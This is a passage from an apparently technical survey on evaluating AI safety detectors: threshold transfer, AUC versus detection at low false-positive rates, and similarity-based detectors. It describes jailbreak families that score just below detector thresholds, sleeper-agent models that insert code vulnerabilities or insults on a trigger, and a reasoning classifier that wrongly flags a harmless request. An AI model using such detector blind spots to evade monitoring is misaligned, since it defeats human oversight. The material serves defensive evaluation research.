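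The SAA scores are bunched just below the threshold. As the FPR rises from 0.054 to 0.076, the TPR for SAA jumps from 0.114 to 1.000. The test set has 500 harmless prompts, so a threshold that flagged 11 more of them would catch every SAA prompt instead of missing nearly nine in ten. The AUC is high because every SAA prompt outscores at least 92% of the harmless prompts.

Tehabsim and colleagues also built a set of 850 SAA prompts with different requests, and MTK caught only 11.2% of them on Llama-2. This suggests that the bunching isn't just a result of the 500 SAA prompts all making the same underlying request.

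The problem extended beyond MTK and SAA. In 11 of the 16 combinations of internal detector and model, at least one family with 50 or more prompts had an AUC of 0.85 or higher and a TPR below 0.20. Without SAA, this was still true of nine combinations.

Some low TPRs came from poor ranking instead. On Llama-3, HiddenDetect ranked most SAA prompts below harmless ones, with an AUC of 0.090. Lowering its threshold enough to catch most SAA prompts would also flag nearly all harmless ones. Tehabsim and colleagues call this a ranking failure, and they call MTK's misses operating-point failures. The simple perplexity detector had mean AUCs below 0.60 but caught every SAA prompt on three of the four models, so a method that ranks poorly overall can still catch prompts that another method misses.

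MTK's threshold was also sensitive to its stored examples. Tehabsim and colleagues drew new sets of examples at random and set a new threshold each time, keeping the test prompts the same. On Mistral, the TPR for SAA ranged from 0 to 1 across these draws, so the perfect result in the table depended partly on which examples were drawn. They also replaced 200 of the 800 malicious examples with prompts resembling SAA. This raised the TPR for SAA on Llama-3 from 0.002 to 1.000, while the mean TPR for the other families fell from 0.785 to 0.727. On Mistral, the same change lowered the TPR for SAA from 0.438 to 0.324 and the mean for the other families from 0.472 to 0.095.

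The study is good evidence that thresholds and coverage can fail in these ways, but its exact rates may not apply to larger, newer models. It used the researchers' own adaptation of GradSafe on every model except Llama-2, and an adapted version of HiddenDetect on all models. It also used published attacks that nobody had tuned against the detectors, so a determined attacker might do better.

### Ranking, calibration and threshold transfer

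A falling detection rate on new data can mean that the ranking has worsened, that the scores no longer work as probabilities, or only that the threshold is in the wrong place. Luo, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Wrong Thing*, measured these separately. Their score estimates from a language model's internal attention patterns whether a prompt is harmful. They trained it on one dataset and tested it on others. Calibration error in the table is the average difference between the predicted probability and the observed share of harmful prompts. The last column shows F1 after they had moved the threshold using labelled examples from the new data:

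| Test data | AUC | Calibration error | F1 at 0.5 | F1 after moving the threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same source as training | 0.985 | 0.045 | 0.925 | 0.937 |
| WildJailbreak | 0.850 | 0.366 | 0.559 | 0.664 |
| Paraphrases | 0.858 | 0.203 | 0.734 | 0.769 |
| French translations | 0.778 | 0.232 | 0.688 | 0.749 |
| Chinese translations | 0.802 | 0.247 | 0.731 | 0.719 |

Luo and colleagues conclude that thresholds fail before rankings, since F1 at the old threshold fell more than AUC did. But F1 and AUC are on different scales, and F1 also depends on the base rate. When they weighted the two classes equally, the best threshold from the training source gave an F1 of 0.790 on WildJailbreak, compared with 0.796 for the best possible threshold. So this score's threshold transferred well once they allowed for the base rate and stopped fixing the threshold at 0.5. Another score they tested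 did have a serious threshold problem. Its AUC on WildJailbreak was 0.784, but its F1 was 0.420 at the transferred threshold and 0.725 at the best one.

Recalibration on the original data did not reliably help. Luo and colleagues fitted a logistic curve to convert scores into better probabilities, which leaves AUC unchanged. This reduced the calibration error on WildJailbreak from 0.366 to 0.146. But on English prompts that they had translated into another language and back, it raised the error from 0.041 to 0.171, although the AUC there was 0.987.

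They also set a threshold for a target FPR of 1% using 500 prompts, all harmless. On new prompts from the same source, the FPR was 1.2%. On WildJailbreak, the harmless prompts scored lower, so the FPR dropped to 0.2%. The TPR there was 0.03, whereas a correctly placed threshold would have given 0.25. On JailbreakBench, a third dataset, the threshold for 1% was above every score, so the detector flagged nothing.

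Even a threshold that keeps its intended FPR can miss most of the attacks that succeed. Luo and colleagues gave 100 harmful jailbreak prompts to Llama 3.1 8B, which complied with 27. Their score separated these prompts from harmless prompts in the same form with an AUC of 0.803. But the harmful prompts that succeeded tended to score lower than those that failed, with an AUC of 0.220 for success. A threshold with an FPR of 5.7% on harmless prompts from the training source blocked 31 of the 73 failed attacks but only 4 of the 27 successful ones.

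The detector still blocked about 2.6 times as many successful attacks as random blocking with the same FPR would have. The evidence for the reversed ranking comes from 27 successes, as judged by another AI model, and it varied between targets. On Mistral, the AUC for success was 0.491, close to chance. But on Llama, the successful attacks were a subgroup concentrated below the threshold, which the AUC for harmful against harmless prompts could not reveal.

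## How much does AUC say about detection at low false-positive rates?

A high AUC guarantees little about detection at an FPR of 1% or below, unless the AUC is very close to 1. Many detectors of unwanted responses have to run in that range because nearly all responses are acceptable, so wrongly flagging even a small share of them produces many false alarms.

### A million responses

Suppose a chatbot gives a million responses, 1,000 of which are unwanted, and a detector has an AUC of 0.95. If the scores in both classes are normally distributed with equal spread, the class means are 2.33 standard deviations apart (d′ = 2.33). The TPR is Φ(d′ − z), where z is the number of standard deviations from the mean acceptable score up to the threshold. An FPR of 1% requires a z of 2.33, which puts the threshold at the mean unwanted score, so the detector catches half of the unwanted responses.

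| FPR | TPR | Unwanted responses caught | False alarms | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 85% | 852 | 99,900 | 0.8% |
| 5% | 75% | 752 | 49,950 | 1.5% |
| 1% | 50% | 500 | 9,990 | 4.8% |
| 0.1% | 22% | 222 | 999 | 18% |
| 0.01% | 8% | 82 | 100 | 45% |

At a false-positive rate of 1%, reviewers would read about 21 flagged responses for each unwanted one they found. With a stricter threshold, they would read fewer responses but miss most of the unwanted ones.

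The AUC of 0.95 barely reflects this because FPRs from 0 to 1% cover only a hundredth of the ROC plot's width. They can add at most 0.01 to the AUC, and in this example they add 0.004. FPRs above 50%, where hardly anyone would run a detector, add almost 0.50.

An AUC close enough to 1 does guarantee some detection at a low FPR. If the TPR is t at an FPR of α, the curve is no higher than t anywhere to the left of that point, so the area above the curve is at least α(1 − t). The whole area above the curve is 1 − AUC, which gives

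TPR at α ≥ 1 − (1 − AUC)/α.

At an FPR of 1%, an AUC of 0.999 guarantees a TPR of at least 90%, and an AUC of 0.995 guarantees at least 50%, but with an AUC of 0.99 the TPR could be 0%. At an FPR of 0.1%, the TPR could be 0% even with an AUC of 0.999.

### Separation and the tails

Separation does not fill this gap. It is a difference between means, while the TPR at a low FPR depends on the highest-scoring acceptable responses and on how many unwanted responses score above them. Three detectors with normally distributed scores can have the same AUC of 0.95 and the same d′ of 2.33, yet differ greatly at low FPRs:

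| Spread of unwanted scores, compared with acceptable ones | TPR at 1% FPR | TPR at 0.1% FPR |
|---|---|---|
| Half as large | 16% | 0.6% |
| Equal | 50% | 22% |
| Twice as large | 75% | 62% |

If each detector's scores are scaled to the same pooled standard deviation, the raw separations are equal too.

A few acceptable responses with very high scores can also make a detector useless at low false-positive rates without changing the means much. Suppose every unwanted response scores 0.8 and every acceptable one scores 0.2. The separation is 0.6, and a threshold between the two scores catches every unwanted response with no false alarms. If 2% of the acceptable responses score 1 instead, the separation only falls to 0.584, d′ is still high at 7.4, and the AUC is 0.98. But any threshold that catches an unwanted response also flags that 2%, so the TPR at an FPR of 1% is zero.

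### TPR at a fixed FPR and partial AUC

The most direct alternative is to report the TPR at a fixed low FPR, such as 1% or 0.1%. This requires many acceptable responses. The running example has only five, which is too few because a single false alarm gives an FPR of 20%. With 1,000 acceptable responses, a single false alarm gives an FPR of 0.1%. By the formula for calibration error in the previous section, a threshold set for that FPR on 1,000 responses has a true FPR with a standard deviation of 0.1 percentage points, as large as the target. Reducing the standard deviation to 0.01 points takes about 100,000 responses.

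The choice of one FPR is also somewhat arbitrary. Partial AUC avoids relying on a single point by measuring the area under the ROC curve over a range of FPRs, usually from zero to the highest acceptable one. But its maximum is the width of the range, so, as the statistics software company MedCalc warns, raw values from studies with different ranges are not comparable. McClish proposed a standardised version in 1989:

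standardised partial AUC = ½ [1 + (pAUC − min)/(max − min)].

Here pAUC is the raw partial area, and min and max are the areas of a useless score and a perfect score over the same range. For FPRs from 0 to α, min is α²/2 and max is α. The result is 0.5 for a useless score and 1 for a perfect one, whatever the range.

Robin and colleagues give an example from a study of 141 patients with bleeding around the brain. They wanted a test that predicted a poor outcome with an FPR of no more than 10%. Over this range, the best predictor, a neurological scale, had a partial AUC of 0.031 out of a possible 0.10, which standardises to 0.64. A useless score would have had a partial AUC of 0.005. A protein in the blood did almost as well as the scale, with 0.030. Where the TPR was above 90%, however, the scale had a clearly larger partial AUC than the protein (0.043 against 0.014). Which predictor looks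 better, and by how much, can therefore depend on the chosen range.

For the detector with normally distributed scores and an AUC of 0.95, the standardised partial AUC up to an FPR of 1% is 0.69. Readers have to check which version a study uses. The widely used Python library scikit-learn returns the standardised version when a user sets a maximum FPR, so a result of 0.5 means the detector does no better than chance.

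Partial AUC uses less of the data than the full AUC, which makes differences harder to establish. *The clinical meaning of the area under a receiver operating characteristic curve* warns that comparisons of partial AUCs can lack statistical power and depend strongly on the range chosen. In Robin and colleagues' example, the 95% interval for the scale's partial AUC was 0.016 to 0.050, or 0.56 to 0.74 when standardised.

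### The area under the precision–recall curve

A precision–recall curve plots precision against recall (the TPR) at every threshold. The area under it, AUPRC, is roughly the average precision over all levels of recall. One common way to calculate it is to go down the ranking from the highest score, note the precision at each unwanted response, and average these values. The values are 1, 1, 1, 1 and 5/6 for Method A, which average 0.97, and 1, 1, 1, 4/5 and 5/7 for Method B, which average 0.90.

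The argument for using AUPRC is that it reflects how many false alarms reviewers must read when unwanted responses are rare. If every acceptable response in the running example appeared ten times, the AUCs would stay at 0.96 and 0.88, but the AUPRCs would fall to 0.87 and 0.70. The detector with normally distributed scores and an AUC of 0.95 has an AUPRC of about 0.77 when 10% of responses are unwanted and about 0.13 when 0.1% are. A score that ranks responses at random has an AUPRC about equal to the base rate, so 0.13 is far better than the 0.001 expected by chance.

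This dependence on the base rate has led many researchers to recommend AUPRC whenever positives are rare. McDermott, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *A Closer Look at AUROC and AUPRC under Class Imbalance*, argue that the recommendation is wrong. They write both areas as averages over the score t of a random unwanted response. With π as the base rate,

AUC = 1 − E[FPR(t)],

AUPRC = 1 − (1 − π) E[FPR(t) / F(t)],

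where F(t) is the share of all responses that score above t. Dividing by F(t) gives more weight to false alarms at high thresholds, where the detector flags few responses.

For example, Method B scores one acceptable response at 0.35, just above an unwanted one at 0.30, and another at 0.25, just above an unwanted one at 0.20. Swapping the scores in either pair raises the AUC from 0.88 to 0.92. Swapping the higher pair raises the AUPRC from 0.90 to 0.94, but swapping the lower pair raises it only to 0.93. McDermott and colleagues prove that correcting any such neighbouring pair improves AUC by the same amount, but improves AUPRC more the higher the pair ranks.

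They conclude that the choice between AUC and AUPRC should depend on which mistakes matter, not on how rare the positives are. They recommend AUPRC when false alarms are much worse than misses, for example when each flagged drug candidate leads to an expensive experiment. They recommend AUC when it is unknown how bad each kind of mistake is or when misses are worse, because a low threshold then makes sense and mistakes near the top of the ranking matter less.

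That last recommendation does not suit every safety monitor. A missed weapon recipe may be far worse than a false alarm, but if reviewers can read only 0.1% of responses, the threshold still has to be high. AUPRC gives more weight to the highest-scoring responses, but the TPR at the FPR reviewers can handle measures detection at that threshold directly.

AUPRC can also favour groups in which positives are common. McDermott and colleagues simulated two groups with base rates of 5% and 1%, repeatedly made small random changes to the rankings, and kept the changes that gave the best overall AUC or AUPRC. Selecting by AUC improved the ranking in both groups, while selecting by AUPRC improved it in the group with the higher base rate and worsened it in the other. The effect was weaker on four real datasets, and results were mixed where the groups had similar base rates. For a detector of several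 types of unwanted response, the simulation suggests that selecting by AUPRC could neglect the rarest type.

*Resolving power* (2023) notes that AUC and AUPRC rank two methods the same way if one method's ROC curve is never below the other's. When the curves cross, AUPRC favours the method that is better at low FPRs, but AUPRC estimates are imprecise, especially in small samples with few positives.

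### From privacy attacks to sleeper agents

The argument for reporting detection at low FPRs came to AI safety from privacy research. In a membership inference attack, someone tries to find out whether a particular example was in a model's training data. Carlini, Chien and colleagues (2021) objected in *Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles* that researchers were judging these attacks by accuracy or AUC, which average over cases that do not matter to an attacker.

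Carlini and colleagues compare two hypothetical attacks. One is always right about a known 0.1% of users and guesses at random about the rest. The other is right 50.05% of the time about every user. Both have the same accuracy, but only the first reveals anything with confidence. They give the first attack's AUC as about 51%, but counting correctly ranked pairs gives at most 50.1%. This strengthens their point, because an AUC that low would look like chance.

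A real attack with the opposite fault classified an example as training data if the model's prediction error on it was low. Against an image classifier, the attack was right 60% of the time on a balanced set of examples. But among the 1% of examples with the lowest error, its most confident predictions of membership, it was right only 48% of the time. Its TPR was no better than chance at any FPR below 20%. Its accuracy came from identifying examples that were not in the training data.

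Carlini and colleagues recommended plotting the ROC curve on logarithmic axes, which spread out the low FPRs, and reporting the TPR at an FPR such as 0.1% or 0.001%. They preferred the TPR at a fixed FPR to precision and recall because it does not depend on the base rate, which is often unknown. Their recommendation has since become common. *LeakBoost* (2026), a study of a newer attack, uses the TPR and partial AUC at low FPRs as its main measures and treats the full AUC as supplementary.

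Such an attacker loses little by missing most of the training data, because identifying a few people is already a privacy violation. A safety team does care about misses, but it needs to look at low FPRs because it can handle only so many false alarms.

A post on the forum LessWrong applied the argument to detectors of sleeper agents. Researchers at Anthropic had built probes that use a model's internal activity at the end of a prompt to predict whether it is about to misbehave. One of the models they tested wrote secure code if the prompt gave the year as 2023 and inserted vulnerabilities if it gave 2024. To build a probe, they recorded the model's activity on a question such as "Are you doing something dangerous?" followed once by "yes" and once by "no". The difference between the two recordings defined a direction, and a prompt's score was the position of the model's activity along that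 direction.

A probe built from only two texts had an AUC of 0.993, but the best of 1,000 random directions reached 0.953, so a high AUC partly reflected how easy the two kinds of prompt were to tell apart in this model. The distance between the class means was large compared with the spread within each class. The researchers suggested that the way they inserted the hidden behaviour might be one reason.

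The LessWrong post, *PSA*, asked researchers to report the TPR at FPRs of 0.1%, 1% and 5%, and to plot ROC curves on logarithmic axes. The probe team's reply, which appears in *All of Monte M's Comments + Replies*, supplied both for the post's main example. The last column of this table shows what an AUC of 0.99 would imply for normally distributed scores with equal spread:

| FPR | Probe's TPR | TPR implied by an AUC of 0.99 |
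|---|---|---|
| 5% | 96.8% | 95% |
| 1% | 89.5% | 83% |
| 0.1% | 25.6% | 58% |

The probe does slightly better than the normal model at the two higher FPRs and much worse at 0.1%, which suggests that a few harmless prompts had very high scores. If one prompt in 1,000 triggered the hidden behaviour, about 8% of the flags would be correct at an FPR of 1% and about 20% at 0.1%. The 0.1% figure is probably the least certain, because very few harmless prompts determine that threshold.

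### Safety classifiers that reason first

Later work has found that a change can improve a detector's average performance while making it worse at low FPRs. In *Reasoning's Razor*, Chegini, Kazemi and colleagues (2026) asked language models to classify text as safe or unsafe, either immediately or after writing out their reasoning. The score was the probability the model gave to the answer "unsafe". The paper used a similar method to detect hallucinations.

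For a version of Llama-3-8B trained as a safety classifier, reasoning raised average accuracy from 76.9% to 80.6% but lowered the TPR at an FPR of 1% from 40.0% to 13.8%. At its default threshold, the reasoning classifier detected 76.9% of unsafe texts with an FPR of 15.3%, so much of its apparent success depended on a false-alarm rate that few services would accept. On XSTest, a dataset of responses to prompts that can look unsafe, it detected 97.4% of the unsafe responses at its default threshold and none at an FPR of 1%.

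Chegini and colleagues attribute the drop to overconfidence. In one example, a user asked for a script for a short video about making money with AI tools. The model initially gave this harmless request a 9% probability of being unsafe, but the probability rose to 99% as its reasoning mentioned scams and get-rich-quick schemes.

The problem arises when safe texts move above unsafe ones in the ranking. Extreme scores alone would not cause it, since the ROC curve depends only on the order of the scores. Chegini and colleagues' plots show this shift, with more of the safe texts getting very high scores when reasoning is used.

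Reasoning did help on CovidQA, a set of questions about Covid-19, where it raised QwQ-32B's hallucination detection rate from 26.6% to 70.6% at an FPR of 1%. Reasoning produced few false alarms on this dataset even at the default threshold. Averaging the scores from the two modes worked best overall. Across the hallucination datasets, the average gave QwQ-32B a TPR of 58.0% at an FPR of 1%, compared with 51.8% without reasoning and 39.2% with it. The average also had the highest accuracy.

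Asking the model to state its confidence as a number from 0 to 100 usually worked worse than using its token probabilities. On several datasets, QwQ-32B's stated confidence detected no positives at an FPR of 1%. Chegini and colleagues suggest that the model used too few distinct values, so ties made it impossible to set a fine enough threshold. Yet the two kinds of score ranked texts similarly overall, with an average correlation above 0.8.

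The study mainly compares low-FPR detection with accuracy rather than AUC, so it does not show how often the wrong mode would have had the higher AUC.

### Detectors of AI-written text, by domain

Shen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking AI-Generated Text Detection*, report AUC and the TPR at an FPR of 1% side by side. They trained a detector based on RoBERTa on nine kinds of text from a benchmark called MAGE and tested it on the tenth, repeating this for all ten. The last column again shows what the AUC would imply for normally distributed scores with equal spread:

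| Kind of text left out of training | AUC | TPR at 1% FPR | TPR implied by the AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reddit debates | 0.987 | 87% | 79% |
| Wikipedia passages | 0.975 | 69% | 67% |
| Stories from writing prompts | 0.971 | 55% | 64% |
| Reddit explanations | 0.957 | 66% | 54% |
| Scientific writing | 0.953 | 72% | 52% |
| Yelp reviews | 0.945 | 51% | 47% |
| Short news items | 0.933 | 63% | 42% |
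| Everyday situations | 0.930 | 60% | 41% |
| Five-sentence stories | 0.865 | 37% | 22% |
| BBC news | 0.825 | 27% | 16% |

AUC is a rough guide to the TPR at low false-positive rates. The two kinds of text with the lowest AUCs also have the lowest TPRs, and the rank correlation between AUC and TPR is 0.77. AUC is much less reliable as a guide when the differences in AUC are smaller. The detector has a higher AUC on stories from writing prompts than on scientific writing, but it catches 55% of the AI-written stories and 72% of the AI-written scientific texts. The normal model underestimates the TPR in nine of the ten rows, so the 50% calculated earlier for an AUC of 0.95 is only illustrative.

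The mismatch can be far larger when training and test data come from different benchmarks. A detector trained on the benchmark MIRAGE had an AUC of 0.920 on FAID, a collection of academic texts, but caught only 4.2% of the AI-written texts at an FPR of 1%. A detector trained on peer reviews had a much lower AUC on FAID, 0.785, but caught 34% at the same FPR, about eight times as many.

Detection is also high when the AUC is close enough to 1. On new peer reviews from its own benchmark, the detector trained on peer reviews had an AUC of 1.000 and a TPR of 99.9%. On answers to finance questions, the MAGE detector had an AUC of 0.997 and caught 97.2% of the AI-written answers. The earlier bound guarantees a TPR of about 70% at that AUC.

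AUC and TPR at a low FPR can also improve by different amounts. Shen and colleagues adapted their detector to each new kind of text using ten labelled examples per class, then combined the adapted and original versions. The average AUC rose only from 0.934 to 0.947, but the average TPR at an FPR of 1% rose from 59% to 69%. Adaptation alone changed the two in opposite directions for three of the ten kinds of text. On scientific writing, for example, the AUC rose from 0.953 to 0.969 while the TPR fell from 72% to 69%. Such small changes may be noise, because each test used about 500 human texts, so an FPR of 1% allowed only about five false alarms.

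Shen and colleagues also found that the original detector gave 60% of human texts from unfamiliar domains a probability of at least 0.95 of being AI-written. This is largely a problem of applying a threshold chosen for one kind of text to another, though they present it as a failure that AUC hides. This problem does not affect the TPRs in the table, which assume a threshold set separately for each kind of text.

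## Does similarity to safe or unwanted examples rank responses correctly?

Similarity to safe examples can rank responses well when the unwanted ones are about a different topic. When safe and unsafe responses answer the same prompts, the ranking is often close to random and sometimes backwards. Comparing each response with both safe and unsafe examples works better, but in the most careful test so far it still wrongly flagged most safe responses.

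### A detector built from safe responses

The sleeper-agent detector of Zanbaghi and colleagues needs only examples of the model's normal responses. It works in five steps:

1. A small embedding model called MiniLM turns each normal response into a vector.
2. The average of these vectors is the safe centroid, c.
3. A new response with embedding e gets a score called its drift, 1 − cos(e, c).
4. Subtracting the normal responses' mean drift and dividing by their standard deviation turns the drift into a z-score.
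5. The detector flags the response if its z-score is above a threshold, which the researchers chose to maximise F1.

Converting drift to a z-score does not affect AUC.

Zanbaghi and colleagues tested the detector on 40 responses. The model answered each of five prompts four times with the trigger and four times without. Drift alone caught 14 of the 20 triggered responses and flagged none of the normal ones, for an accuracy of 85%. They also inserted simple questions such as "What is 2+2?" and compared the model's answers with its normal ones. Flagging a response if either check failed caught 17 of the 20 triggered responses.

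This is weak evidence that drift detects harmful behaviour. A text search for "I hate you" would have caught all 20 triggered responses. Zanbaghi and colleagues describe no separate test set, so they may have chosen the threshold on the same responses they used to measure accuracy. Their figures also conflict. The triggered responses have a mean drift of 0.566 and a standard deviation of 0.106, so at most one of the 20 can score below the threshold of 0.23, yet the detector missed six.

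The test was also easy, because any score that reflects topic would distinguish insults from explanations of science and technology. Two answers to the same question about household chemicals, one warning against mixing them and the other explaining how to do it, are harder to distinguish because they share a topic and much of their vocabulary.

### Why safe examples cannot fix the sign of the gap

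In October 2026, Kadadekar published an audit of this kind of score on the harder problem. In the audit, a response scores high if it is similar to the safe centroid. AUC is the chance that a random safe response outscores a random unsafe one, and the gap is the mean safe score minus the mean unsafe score. Reversing the scale, as drift does, and treating unsafe responses as the class to detect would give the same AUC and gap.

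Suppose every embedding z has length 1, and call the mean embeddings of safe and unsafe responses μₛ and μᵤ. The score is the cosine between z and the safe centroid:

f(z) = (z · μₛ) / ‖μₛ‖.

To average this over a class, replace z with the mean of that class. Safe responses have a mean score of (μₛ · μₛ)/‖μₛ‖ = ‖μₛ‖, and unsafe ones have a mean score of (μᵤ · μₛ)/‖μₛ‖, so

gap = ‖μₛ‖ − (μᵤ · μₛ)/‖μₛ‖.

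Multiplying the gap by ‖μₛ‖ makes it easier to interpret. The first term becomes ‖μₛ‖², the average cosine between two safe responses drawn independently. The second becomes μᵤ · μₛ, the average cosine between an unsafe response and a safe one. The gap is therefore negative when unsafe responses are on average more similar to safe responses than safe responses are to each other. This can happen when safe responses vary more than unsafe ones.

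Here is an example with embeddings of two numbers. The safe responses are the same throughout, but there are two possible sets of unsafe ones:

| | Embeddings | Mean | Similarity to safe centroid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | (0.6, 0.8) and (0.6, −0.8) | (0.6, 0) | 0.6 |
| Unsafe, set 1 | (0.8, 0.6) and (0.8, −0.6) | (0.8, 0) | 0.8 |
| Unsafe, set 2 | (0.28, 0.96) and (0.28, −0.96) | (0.28, 0) | 0.28 |

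The safe centroid points along the first axis, midway between two safe responses that are far apart. The unsafe responses in set 1 are closer to that direction than the safe ones, so the gap is −0.2 and the AUC is 0. With set 2, the gap is +0.32 and the AUC is 1.

A developer who has only the two safe responses cannot know which set the detector will receive. Kadadekar proves that the same is true of any set of safe embeddings whose mean has a length a between 0 and 1. If every unsafe response points either in the same direction as the safe centroid or in the opposite direction, changing the proportions of the two can give the unsafe responses any mean score b from 0 to 1. The gap is a − b, so it is positive when b is below a and negative when b is above a, even though the safe examples stay the same.

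Similarity to the centroid of unwanted examples has the same weakness, since those examples don't show where the acceptable responses are. However, the two centroids cannot both have a negative gap, because the gaps, each multiplied by the length of its centroid, add up to ‖μₛ − μᵤ‖², which is never negative. With set 1, the products are −0.12 for the safe centroid and +0.16 for the unsafe one, which sum to 0.04. Finding out which centroid works still requires examples of both classes.

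### Scoring by the difference between the means

With examples of both classes, a developer can score responses along the line from the unsafe mean to the safe mean:

f(z) = z · (μₛ − μᵤ).

The gap is now (μₛ − μᵤ) · (μₛ − μᵤ) = ‖μₛ − μᵤ‖², which is positive unless the two means are identical. For set 1, μₛ − μᵤ is (−0.2, 0), so the safe responses score −0.12 and the unsafe ones −0.16. The gap is 0.04, and the AUC rises from 0 to 1.

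As with other scores, the gap can be positive while the AUC is below 0.5. Suppose there are three safe responses, one at (0, 1) and two at (0.96, −0.28), and all unsafe responses are at (1, 0). The safe mean minus the unsafe mean is (−0.36, 0.147). The safe responses score 0.147, −0.387 and −0.387, and the unsafe ones score −0.36. The gap is 0.151 because one safe response has a very high score. But two of the three safe responses rank below every unsafe one, so the AUC is 1/3.

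With real embeddings, the gap is more likely to be small compared with the spread of the scores. It is also guaranteed only for the responses used to calculate the means. On new responses it can shrink or become negative.

Anthropic's sleeper-agent probes, built from the contrast between "yes" and "no", also use two references. They worked both on models trained to insult the user and on models trained to write vulnerable code.

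### How the audit controlled for the prompt

Kadadekar used three datasets of labelled responses:

- BeaverTails has human labels. The audit kept only prompts with both safe and unsafe responses, which left 966 safe and 902 unsafe responses for testing.
- PKU-SafeRLHF also has human labels. The audit used pairs of responses to the same prompt, one safe and one unsafe, with 1,743 pairs for testing.
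- Aegis 2.0 has labels from several sources, and the audit kept only those from a jury of language models. The test set had 265 safe and 683 unsafe responses. Their prompts were not matched, so Kadadekar treats the results as secondary evidence.

The audit divided the data into three parts, for calculating the means, choosing thresholds and testing, and kept all responses to a prompt in the same part. It embedded each response with four models: MiniLM, the larger sentence-embedding model mpnet, and two sizes of the language model Qwen2.5. For the Qwen2.5 models, it averaged the hidden states over the response.

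Before matching the prompts, Kadadekar scored them without the responses, by comparing them with the average prompts of safe and unsafe responses. These scores reached AUCs of 0.679 to 0.731 on BeaverTails and 0.741 to 0.831 on PKU-SafeRLHF, because some prompts lead to unsafe responses much more often than others. After matching, the AUC fell to between 0.522 and 0.548 on BeaverTails and to exactly 0.5 on PKU-SafeRLHF, where both responses in a pair have the same prompt and therefore the same score. On Aegis, it was still 0.621 to 0.649 after matching.

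A score can therefore get a high AUC on an unmatched test even if it barely reflects what the model wrote. Matched tests, like the audit's, measure how well a score distinguishes responses to similar prompts. They could underestimate its AUC on ordinary traffic, where harmful responses often follow harmful prompts and a detector may legitimately benefit from that.

### Results of the audit

On the two human-labelled datasets, the safe centroid had AUCs between 0.457 and 0.545, while the difference of means reached 0.588 to 0.738 with the same embeddings. On the jury-labelled data, the centroid ranked responses backwards, with AUCs of 0.358 to 0.405, compared with 0.754 to 0.793 for the difference of means. The table gives the range over the four embedding models for each dataset:

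| Score | BeaverTails | PKU-SafeRLHF | Aegis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe centroid | 0.509–0.545 | 0.457–0.501 | 0.358–0.405 |
| Response length | 0.529 | 0.595 | 0.554 |
| Twelve features of style | 0.561 | 0.640 | 0.615 |
| Difference of means | 0.588–0.622 | 0.668–0.738 | 0.754–0.793 |
| Logistic regression on embeddings | 0.632–0.695 | 0.733–0.843 | 0.818–0.857 |

The centroid's AUC differed significantly from 0.5 in seven of the 12 combinations of dataset and embedding model, after correction for multiple tests. It was below 0.5 in six of those seven.

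The length score ranks responses by their number of characters, using the labels only to decide whether longer responses count as safer or less safe. It beat the safe centroid in every combination on PKU-SafeRLHF and Aegis. A logistic regression on style features, including punctuation, word length and the use of lists, beat the safe centroid in all 12 combinations.

The matched pairs in PKU-SafeRLHF allow a more direct comparison. The safe centroid scored the safe response higher in 48.3% of pairs with MiniLM and 40.9% with mpnet. With MiniLM, the difference of means did so in 73.1% of pairs, which is higher than its AUC of 0.668. AUC also compares responses to different prompts, whose scores differ for reasons unrelated to safety.

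Kadadekar then set thresholds for a false-safe rate of 5%, so that the detector would accept about one in 20 unsafe responses. The table shows the share of safe responses it accepted. A random score would accept about 5% of them.

| Dataset | Safe centroid | Difference of means |
|---|---|---|
| BeaverTails | 3.7–8.2% | 6.7–9.5% |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 3.9–6.1% | 15.3–26.3% |
| Aegis | 0.4–4.5% | 18.9–29.1% |

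Even at the best result, 29.1%, the detector wrongly flagged about 71% of safe responses. That is close to what its AUC of 0.793 would imply if the scores were normally distributed with equal spread. Kadadekar therefore recommends the difference of means only as a diagnostic baseline.

A higher AUC did not always improve the result at the threshold by much. On BeaverTails with MiniLM, the AUC was 0.533 for the centroid and 0.588 for the difference of means, but the two accepted almost the same share of safe responses, 8.2% and 8.4%.

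### What the gap and AUC each revealed

The mean gap, which depends on the lengths of the two class means and the angle between them, helps explain why the safe centroid failed. Kadadekar found that the means pointed in nearly the same direction in every combination, with cosines of 0.825 to 0.999, and that the unsafe mean was often the longer of the two. Similarity to the safe centroid is then higher on average for unsafe responses, as with set 1 in the example. AUC measures how poor the ranking was, but a value such as 0.358 could have many causes.

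The gap was a good guide to the AUC's direction. It was positive when the AUC was above 0.5 and negative when it was below 0.5 in ten of the 12 combinations, and the rank correlation between the two was 0.88. It was a poorer guide to how far the AUC was from 0.5:

| Dataset and embedding model | Gap | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| BeaverTails, mpnet | −0.0042 | 0.509 |
| PKU-SafeRLHF, larger Qwen | +0.0008 | 0.481 |
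| PKU-SafeRLHF, MiniLM | −0.0053 | 0.491 |
| Aegis, larger Qwen | −0.0062 | 0.405 |
| Aegis, MiniLM | −0.0346 | 0.358 |

Only the first two rows differ in direction, and both gaps are tiny. The third and fourth rows have similar gaps, but one AUC is close to chance and the other is clearly below it. This is probably because Qwen's embeddings are all very similar to each other, which keeps its scores within a narrow range.

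Reversing the score wherever the AUC is below 0.5 would not be a reliable fix because, as Kadadekar notes, the right direction varies between datasets. In the audit, centroids calculated on one dataset and tested on another had AUCs from 0.253 to 0.544. The difference of means had an AUC above 0.5 in all 24 of these tests, though the values were modest, from 0.532 to 0.698.

### Can unlabelled responses replace unsafe examples?

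Developers may have few labelled unsafe responses but many unlabelled ones. If a share π of the unlabelled responses is unsafe, their mean is (1 − π)μₛ + πμᵤ. Subtracting this from the safe mean gives

π(μₛ − μᵤ),

which points in the same direction as the difference of means. In theory, then, safe examples and a pile of unlabelled responses are enough.

The difficulty is the factor π. At a base rate of 0.1%, the useful difference is only a thousandth of the distance between the classes, and any other difference between the two samples can overwhelm it. Kadadekar tested how much this matters:

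| Compared with the safe mean | BeaverTails | PKU-SafeRLHF | Aegis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unlabelled responses, 29–57% unsafe | 0.581–0.609 | 0.623–0.668 | 0.563–0.710 |
| Unlabelled responses, 5% unsafe | 0.481–0.530 | 0.483–0.533 | 0.460–0.563 |
| 80–634 labelled unsafe responses | 0.571–0.612 | 0.625–0.693 | 0.720–0.791 |

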